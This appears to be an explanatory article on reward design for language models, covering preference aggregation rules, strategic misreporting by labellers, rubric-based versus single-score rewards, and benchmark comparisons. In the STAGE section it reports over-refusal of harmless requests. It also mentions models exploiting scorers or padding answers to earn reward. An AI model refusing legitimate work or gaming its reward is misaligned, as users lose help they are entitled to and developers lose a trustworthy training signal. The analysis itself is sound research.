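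The product rule selects F. It comes from Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies together the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, taken here as 0. Doubling all of one group's ratings doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, so a group can't benefit from scaling up its ratings. But the choice depends on what each group would get without an agreement. If group 3 could count on 0.5, F would offer it no gain, and the rule would select G.

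If each group had a separate model, each could get its favourite answer, for an average rating of 0.82. A single model that users steer with weights could do the same. But some decisions, such as whether to help with a dangerous request, affect people other than the user, and a society may want one answer for everyone in those cases. Halpern and colleagues also warn that fitting a model to each user can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think.

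The same rules apply to objective weights. Averaging people's weights gives the same reward as averaging their weighted sums, because the reward is linear in the weights. Medians work less well. If three people each put 0.8 on a different objective and 0.1 on the other two, all three medians are 0.1, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives equal weights, which none of the three wanted.

### Scales, exaggeration and who gets asked

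When people give explicit numbers, rescaling each person's numbers, as Whitfill and Slocum did with labellers' prices, can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer rescales the ratings in the example with A, B and C so that everyone's worst answer gets 0 and best gets 1. The second group's ratings of 0.8, 1 and 0.9 become 0, 1 and 0.5, and A's lead over B in the average falls from 0.46 to 0.14. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether rescaling corrects for the group's scoring habits or exaggerates a mild preference.

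People can also exaggerate. Suppose five people state the weight they want on caution, and their honest answers are 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last person says 1 instead of 0.6, the average rises from 0.48 to 0.56, much closer to what that person wants, while the median stays at 0.5.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences when they choose between answers. In the example with A, B and C, the 60% who prefer A can pretend to like C more than B. B's average win rate then drops from 70% to 40%, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count has long been known to reward this kind of misreporting.

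*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which one labeller disagrees with all the others and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. If the training method maximises average welfare, this labeller alone can bring the policy's average utility close to zero. The paper also proves that max-min training can be manipulated. For example, a group that rates everything low becomes the worst-off group, and training then concentrates on pleasing it.

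Ruling out manipulation entirely has an even bigger drawback. By a classic voting theorem, any method that never rewards misreporting must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, with $k$ labellers, such a method can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility, or 1% with a hundred labellers.

They therefore settle for making dishonesty nearly pointless. Their method fits a separate reward to each labeller's choices, expressed as weights on known features of an answer, and works out a margin of error for each. It takes the median weight on each feature and trains the policy that does best under the most pessimistic weights within the margins. With $n$ comparisons per labeller and $d$ features, a labeller's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The shortfall in average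 utility is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\, k \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ measures how well the comparisons cover the answers that matter. More labellers shrink the left-hand term but enlarge the other, so keeping the latter constant with four times as many labellers takes sixteen times as many comparisons from each of them.

The guarantee also assumes that the policy can set each feature independently of the others. If the features are helpfulness and harmlessness, a policy can then maximise both at once, which removes the conflict that made the weights matter. The median may still be a sensible precaution where objectives compete, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

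A simpler defence is to give everyone 100 points to divide among the objectives, which stops people from rating everything as vital. But people can still move their points to where they will have the most effect. Someone who values safety at 60 and brevity at 40 may put all 100 on brevity, expecting others to put enough points on safety. A fixed budget also gives the same influence to people with a great deal at stake and people who hardly care. Moral Graph Elicitation doesn't collect numbers, so it can't measure how strongly anyone feels.

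No aggregation rule can account for people who were never asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot for high-school students, most of them from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on a preference score makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 0.9 to a low-income student and −0.05 to anyone else, whose time it wastes. If 20% of respondents have low incomes, the average effect is +0.14, and ratings would help. If only 4% do, the average is −0.01, and even honest ratings lead to the wrong decision.

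The standard correction is to weight respondents so that the sample matches the population. Here, each low-income respondent would count six times as much as any other, which would also magnify that respondent's mistakes and exaggerations. Collecting more labels from the right people is better but costs more. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a way to allocate a limited budget by estimating which questions, put to which people, would most improve a stated welfare objective. In one test, the method gave priority to poorly represented individuals and to one group, which somebody had to choose. It collected human labels for 20% of the comparisons and used AI-generated labels for the rest. Policies trained only on AI labels predicted people's preferences less well than policies trained only on true labels, and this mix closed 75–86% of the gap.

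### Learning the value systems of groups

A developer can try to infer the weights people give their values from the choices they make, even if they can't put numbers on those values themselves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society roughly agrees on what each value means in practice but disagrees on how much each one counts. They learn one reward for each value, which everyone shares, and a separate set of weights for each of a few groups.

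1. **Ask two kinds of question.** Each participant compares two courses of action, saying which one better serves each value and which one they prefer overall.
2. **Fit and sort.** The algorithm fits the shared rewards and the groups' weights to these answers. It assigns each participant to the group whose weights best predict their choices, refits, and repeats.
3. **Train.** A single policy takes a set of weights as input and learns to maximise the matching weighted sum.
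4. **Ask again.** Participants compare behaviour that the partly trained policy has produced, and the algorithm updates the rewards, weights and groups.

The tests used simulated participants in two small artificial worlds. In one, 15 firefighters with five different value systems weigh professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the other, 28 drivers with fourteen value systems weigh reaching a destination against safety and comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran each method ten times. The table gives the average share of participants' overall preferences that the learned groups predicted correctly on comparisons not used in training.

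| Method | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons, no follow-up questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Earlier multi-objective method | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method found four or five groups of firefighters, while the fixed-data method found only two. With drivers, the new method needed four to six groups to represent the fourteen value systems, compared with five to nine for the earlier method.

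The fixed-data method's results show why the follow-up questions matter. Its firefighter model predicted over 91% of preferences, but the policies trained on it were useless, with a hypervolume of 0 against about 39 for the new method. The learned rewards were accurate on the recorded behaviour but not on the new behaviour that training produced. Developers run a similar risk with language models when they fit group rewards to an old set of answers.

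These results are encouraging about the algorithm but provide little evidence about people, because the simulated participants all understood each value in exactly the same way. Real people often disagree about what safety or fairness requires. Having separate groups also doesn't guarantee different behaviour, since in some runs two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy.

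### Training language models for several groups

For language models, the most direct way to protect a minority is max-min training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward model for each group, then trains the policy to maximise the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest, minus the usual KL penalty. In one experiment, part of the population wanted positive text and part wanted short text, and the trained model gave answers that were both. This is a fairly easy test, because the two preferences are compatible.

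When interests do conflict, max-min can take more from the majority than it gives the minority. In the example with A, B and C, applying it to the average ratings would give A 82% of the time and B 18%, so both groups would average 0.84. Always giving A would yield 1 for the majority and 0.8 for the minority, so max-min raises the minority's average by 0.04 and lowers the majority's by 0.16.

The worst-off group is often the one with the least data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) argues that max-min training then depends on the least accurate reward model. It instead learns features of answers from all groups together, and learns only the remaining differences separately for each group. This should help a minority that shares much with the majority. If the groups have nothing in common, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

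*APPA* (2026) changes how it combines the groups' rewards during PPO training, and reports both the average and the minimum score across groups. Reporting both is good practice, since a method can easily raise one by lowering the other. But each group's score is an average over all test questions, so the minimum could be high even if the model does very badly for a group on a few questions.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) isolates the effect of averaging in an experiment with controlled preference data. It finds that a single pooled objective consistently serves minority groups worse, and that keeping the groups' preferences separate during reward learning is a promising alternative. The experiment used fixed groups and changed only the reward-learning stage, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a deployed chatbot.

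A developer can also put off choosing a rule. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies on the Pareto front, though someone still has to pick one of those policies.

Bargaining rules have been tested less on groups of people. *GTAlign* (2025) compares a product of two rewards with a linear sum, and the product gave the highest social welfare, with an average improvement of 7.2% across tasks. But its two parties are the user and the language model, whose interests probably conflict less than those of two groups who disagree about how to discipline a child.

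## Compared with training on one preference score

Nearly every method so far, from question values to bargaining between groups, ultimately gives the trainer one number per answer, as a preference score does. Suppose people choose between answers according to 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × brevity, with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. With enough comparisons, the fitted score ranks answers in the same order as the weighted sum, so training on either favours the same answers. The two kinds of reward differ in who sets the trade-off, when they set it, and whether anyone can inspect and change it.

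| Reward | Who sets the trade-off | When | How to inspect it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score fitted to choices | Labellers, through their choices | During data collection | Edit answers and see how the score moves | Collect new comparisons and refit |
| Overall rating from a judge model | The judge model | At every rating | Compare its ratings of edited answers | Rewrite the judge's instructions |
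| Weighted sum of separate scores | The developer | Before training | Read the weights and measure their effect | Change a weight and train again |
| Separate scores, adjustable weights | The user or developer | After training | Read the weights and measure their effect | Choose new weights |

### The dispute over a single reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went further and proposed that maximising reward could also account for intelligence. Only the claim about goals matters for choosing a training signal.

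Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the statement by Silver and colleagues that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". A weighted sum can't select every outcome on the Pareto front, and no single number can represent some priorities, such as a strict order in which safety comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. A large weight on safety only approximates that order. With a weight of 1,000 on safety and 1 on helpfulness, the expected weighted sum still rises when a model gains one point of helpfulness and its chance of giving a harmful answer goes up by 1 in 2,000, because the expected loss is only 0.5.

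The objection about the Pareto front applies to weighted sums, but not to single numbers in general. The lower of two scores is also a single number, and ranking responses by it puts the general advice on sleeping tablets first, which no weighted sum does.

Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are harder to rebut. The engineers who build a system are rarely the people who should decide its trade-offs, and priorities change after release. If something goes wrong, a reviewer with separate scores can see which objective the system sacrificed and what another trade-off would have produced. With a single reward, the reviewer learns only that the chosen action scored highest. Vamplew and colleagues therefore recommend learning policies for many trade-offs, choosing one, reviewing its results, and switching to another if necessary.

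### When one number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including gambles between outcomes. They prove that a single reward, with suitable discounting of later steps, can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

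- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when the same chance of C dilutes both options.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor that depends only on that step.

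With the first four conditions, which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, each outcome has a utility $u$, and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes:

$$u(pA + (1-p)C) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C)$$

Temporal indifference lets the trainer compute the reward from the latest step alone. This condition matters little for language models, because the scorer usually reads the whole answer. The other four conditions can all fail.

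**Completeness** fails when a labeller finds one answer safer and the other more useful, and has no view on which is better overall. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals of this kind. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that trainers commonly discard such comparisons as errors. Their method instead lets people label a pair "incomparable", which differs from "equally good", and fits a separate utility for each objective.

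Suppose one answer is 2 points better than another on helpfulness and 2 points worse on safety. With equal weights, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split, just as it does for two identical answers. With one choice of settings, Drago and colleagues' model predicts the label "incomparable" 82% of the time for this pair and 22% for the identical answers. But their model is harder to fit. They prove that no model with the behaviour they want can have a convex loss, so fitting may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

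Pooled preferences can violate transitivity even if each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank answer A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A preference score fitted to these choices gives all three answers the same value, as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

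**Independence** fails when a developer sets a floor on an average, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained problems in general. Suppose the developer wants the most helpful answers to the sleeping-tablet question, with a floor of 0.45 on average harmlessness. The developer prefers always giving general advice to always giving full instructions, because only the advice meets the floor. Now suppose the model refuses half the time in both cases. Instructions mixed with refusals average 0.5 on both objectives, while advice mixed with refusals averages 0.225 on helpfulness and 0.725 on harmlessness. Both mixtures meet the floor, and the one with full instructions is more helpful, so the preference reverses.

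**Continuity** fails in the same example. A mixture that gives instructions 55% of the time and refuses otherwise exactly meets the floor and is more helpful than general advice. Any higher chance of instructions puts the mixture below the floor and makes it worse than the advice, so no mixture is exactly as good as the advice. A developer can avoid both failures by subtracting a fixed penalty for each harmful answer, but must then choose its size.

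Ordinary preference training already departs from the reward hypothesis, because the KL penalty depends on how often the policy gives an answer as well as on the answer itself. Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from their often irrational behaviour. This distinction is a better defence of the hypothesis than of preference scores, because developers fit those scores to behaviour.

### What a choice leaves out

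A preference score can also fall short because the comparisons behind it contain less information than verdicts on individual criteria. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these verdicts determine which of two answers scores higher, but can't be recovered from knowing which answer won. With three equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, each answer has 8 possible sets of verdicts, so a pair has 64. Knowing only that the first answer is better leaves 22 of them possible.

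Training on one preference score loses detail about individual criteria. That loss matters only if somebody needs the detail. Suppose people's overall choices depend on the average gap between two answers across eight criteria, and the answers are nearly level. If all choices are equally noisy, one overall comparison gives 1/64 as much statistical information about a given criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion. Eight overall comparisons therefore give one eighth as much information about each criterion as eight direct comparisons, one per criterion. Both sets give the same amount of information about the average gap.

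Most trainers discard the detail when they add up the verdicts. Different sets of verdicts can produce the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. The policy then gets one number per answer, just as it would from a preference score, and only a developer who logs the verdicts benefits from the extra information. Yazdani and colleagues use more of this information by treating the verdicts as evidence of an answer's overall quality and giving more influence to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over standard GRPO. But a criterion's influence then depends on how well it distinguishes answers, which may not match how much the developer cares about it.

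Some errors in the recorded verdicts can also leave the ranking unchanged. When Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by hand, they agreed with 90.9% of its verdicts, weighted by importance, and with its ranking in 48 of 50 pairs. The disagreements were mostly about more subjective criteria, such as completeness and clarity.

### One overall score against fifteen

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, came close to a controlled comparison. They trained two models with PPO on the same 20,000 prompts for 600 steps, using Qwen3-235B as the judge. The reward covered 15 criteria, including accuracy, candour and creativity, in one of three ways:

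- **One overall score.** The judge reads the list of criteria and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 5.
- **An equal-weight sum.** The judge gives a mark from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the trainer averages the 15 marks.
- **Stages.** A 50-step trial ranks the criteria by difficulty. Training starts with the hardest and adds one at a time, once recent rewards are steady or a time limit passes. Earlier criteria stay in the reward, and those with the lowest scores get somewhat larger weights.

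GPT-5-chat then scored the models on 16 tests. The last two columns leave out two tests from OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse the right requests.

| Reward | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B, without OR-Bench | Llama 3 8B, without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.78 | 52.38 | 34.4 | 55.3 |
| One overall score | 39.32 | 57.59 | 40.7 | 59.4 |
| Equal-weight sum | 39.18 | 56.71 | 40.9 | 59.3 |
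| Stages | 44.81 | 62.93 | 40.3 | 60.6 |

Splitting the judgement into 15 marks and averaging them did no better than giving a single mark, even though the average can take 61 values and the single mark only five. Each figure comes from one run, so the small differences between the two methods mean little.

Adding criteria in stages gained over 5 points, but almost all of that came from OR-Bench. On the small model, the score for toxic requests rose from 54 with training on one overall score to 89 with training in stages, and the score for harmless requests that models tend to refuse rose from 5 to 64. This could be a valuable gain, since safety and helpfulness conflict on these requests. The adaptive weights probably contributed more to this gain than the order of the stages. With these weights but without the stability checks or difficulty ranking, the small model already scored 88 and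 51 on the two tests, although its average over all 16 tests was only 38.1.

Keeping earlier criteria in the reward also seems important. When Tong and colleagues adapted a method that trains on one criterion after another, the small model's average fell below 7. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did better with a similar method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, which optimises one group of rubric criteria at a time. It beat fixed weighted sums on HealthBench with models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The method chooses the next group according to current performance, so it can return to a neglected one, which may explain the difference.

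### Rubrics against a single rating

*Rubrics as Rewards* tests whether written criteria help a judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 after reading only the prompt and the answer. The best rubric method achieved relative improvements over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA. The experiment that compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones also tested judges without a rubric, which shows where the gain came from.

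| What the judge had besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

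Every method in the table ends with one rating from 1 to 10, and the methods differ in what the judge reads before giving it, so the comparison doesn't test explicit weights against a single number. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics. The gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, is much smaller but is better evidence that the benefit extends beyond rubric-scored tests.

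*AMARIS* (2026) found a similar advantage for rubrics that a system improves during training. With the same judge, training on one score without criteria did worse on all seven benchmarks, even when the judge saw a reference answer. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 points and was largest in writing. Part of the advantage may come from revising the rubrics, since training on a single score has no equivalent step.

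In all these comparisons, the single score is a judge model's rating, not a preference score fitted to people's choices. Yu and colleagues' experiments with question values don't test such a score either, because their baseline rewarded only correctness. *Preference Orchestrator* did include one, a single reward model that beat equally weighted scores on Arena-Hard but lost to scores whose weights were predicted from each prompt. That result fits the one from *STAGE*, in that separate scores help when the weights are good but may not help when the scores are weighted equally.

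*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fitted rewards to comparisons from teachers with conflicting goals, though for simulated robots and vehicles. In one task, one teacher wanted fast movement and the other wanted slow, energy-efficient movement. Training on a single reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons made almost no progress on either goal, while training on separate models came close to matching training on the true rewards. But averaging the separately learned rewards also failed, so better reward models weren't enough. The successful method kept six policies and scored each teacher's goal using the best policy for that teacher, while the averaging methods produced only one policy.

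### Where a preference score does better

Judges that use rubrics aren't always more accurate than a model that outputs one preference score. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tests how often different scorers identify the better answer. Skywork, a single-score model, averaged 90.3 on three general benchmarks, compared with 87.2 for a judge using learned rubrics and 87.0 for the judge without rubrics. When the judge was prompted to write its own rubrics, its average fell to 78.5, so bad rubrics can make a judge less accurate than having none.

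Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the safety parts of two benchmarks, Skywork scored 95.7 and 96.7, while the learned rubrics scored 82.8 and 72.4. Skywork's developers had trained it on preference data collected for safety, so its lead there may owe more to the data than to using a single number. The rubrics did better on following precise instructions, scoring 81.9 to Skywork's 64.1. These tests measure how accurately a scorer judges existing answers, and one that does well may still be easy to exploit in training.

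A preference score can also reflect qualities that nobody wrote down. Readers can recognise a tactful condolence letter or a well-timed joke without being able to list what makes it good. A written list of criteria can miss such qualities, as the medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. But on writing tasks, judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's response in nearly every pair, so the writing criteria seem to have captured most of what mattered.

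However, overall judgements aren't reliable in every subject. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the rubric-trained model in about 99% of pairs with a winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90%. A single preference score from either judge would have hidden that disagreement. Overall judgements can also reward unwritten qualities that are undesirable. Song describes judge models that favour longer answers, answers from their own model family, and whichever answer comes first. Preference models fitted to people's choices can learn similar biases.

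Finally, a developer who uses a single preference score does not have to set weights. Setting them well requires understanding the scales, the overlap between criteria and the effect of normalisation. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses rubrics itself but describes single preference scores as the standard reward in preference training and a strong baseline. It adds that a single number can hide which criterion decided a judgement, which makes faults harder to find.

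### What the signals cost

Choosing between two options is quick. In *LEMUR*, two of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of short video clips in under 30 minutes, or under nine seconds per pair. Comparing two long answers on medicine takes far longer, but the labeller still gives only one verdict. By contrast, someone has to write a rubric's criteria for every prompt, and someone has to choose and defend explicit objective weights.

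The computation needed to score answers during training depends on how many judgements each answer needs. In a run of 300 steps with 512 answers per step, a preference model scores each answer once, for a total of 153,600 scores. Xie and colleagues' set of science questions averages 7.52 criteria per question, so judging each criterion separately would take about 1.16 million verdicts. Trainers often send the whole list of criteria at once, which brings the number of requests back to 153,600, though each one takes longer to process. In *STAGE*, the judge returned all 15 marks in a single request.

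Developers can also reduce the time each verdict takes. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier to read verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, without changing the model itself. The classifier scored 0.84 against GPT-4o's labels on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 for the model's written verdicts. Using the classifier as the reward for GRPO raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge instead raised the score only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The classifier first needs GPT-4o's labels on about 1,000 questions, and it may need new labels for a different subject.

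Skipping some criteria saves money too. Yazdani and colleagues judged answers on only half of the criteria, choosing those that were most informative for the current answers. The resulting models scored within 0.1 points of models trained using GRPO with every criterion judged. Developers should still always judge safety criteria that answers rarely fail, because this kind of selection would treat them as uninformative until an answer failed one.

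### Choosing a signal

The best choice depends on whether a program can check the answer, whether someone can write down what a good answer contains, and whether the trade-off will need to change.

| Task | Signal to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | A correctness check | The check is cheap and leaves little room for style to earn reward. |
| Exams with a mark for each question | A correctness check multiplied by the question's value | The marks define the goal, though the evidence for a gain in training is still thin. |
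| Instructions with exact requirements | Separate checks or criteria | A learned score can miss a broken requirement in an otherwise attractive answer. |
| Fiction, humour and conversation | A preference score, with a rubric for any firm requirements | Readers recognise quality here more easily than they can define it. |
| Medical and other expert advice | A rubric with criteria that must hold together | Experts can name the essential points, and grouping makes it harder to replace them with easy extras. |
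| Refusing dangerous requests | A separate safety score with a floor | Helpfulness can't easily make up for harm, and a score trained on safety data can judge well. |
| Products whose users want different trade-offs | Separate scores with weights that users can adjust | One model can serve several preferences without new labels. |
| One policy for groups that disagree | Ratings recorded by group, with a stated rule for combining them | A pooled preference score would apply the Borda count without anyone choosing it. |
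| A general assistant on a small budget | One preference score | Choices are cheap to collect, and badly chosen weights can do worse than a single score. |

A developer can use several of these signals for one model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining correctness checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also helps to reserve one kind of signal for testing. People's overall choices can reveal that a rubric rewards padding, and a short list of essential criteria can reveal that a preference score rewards charm over accuracy.
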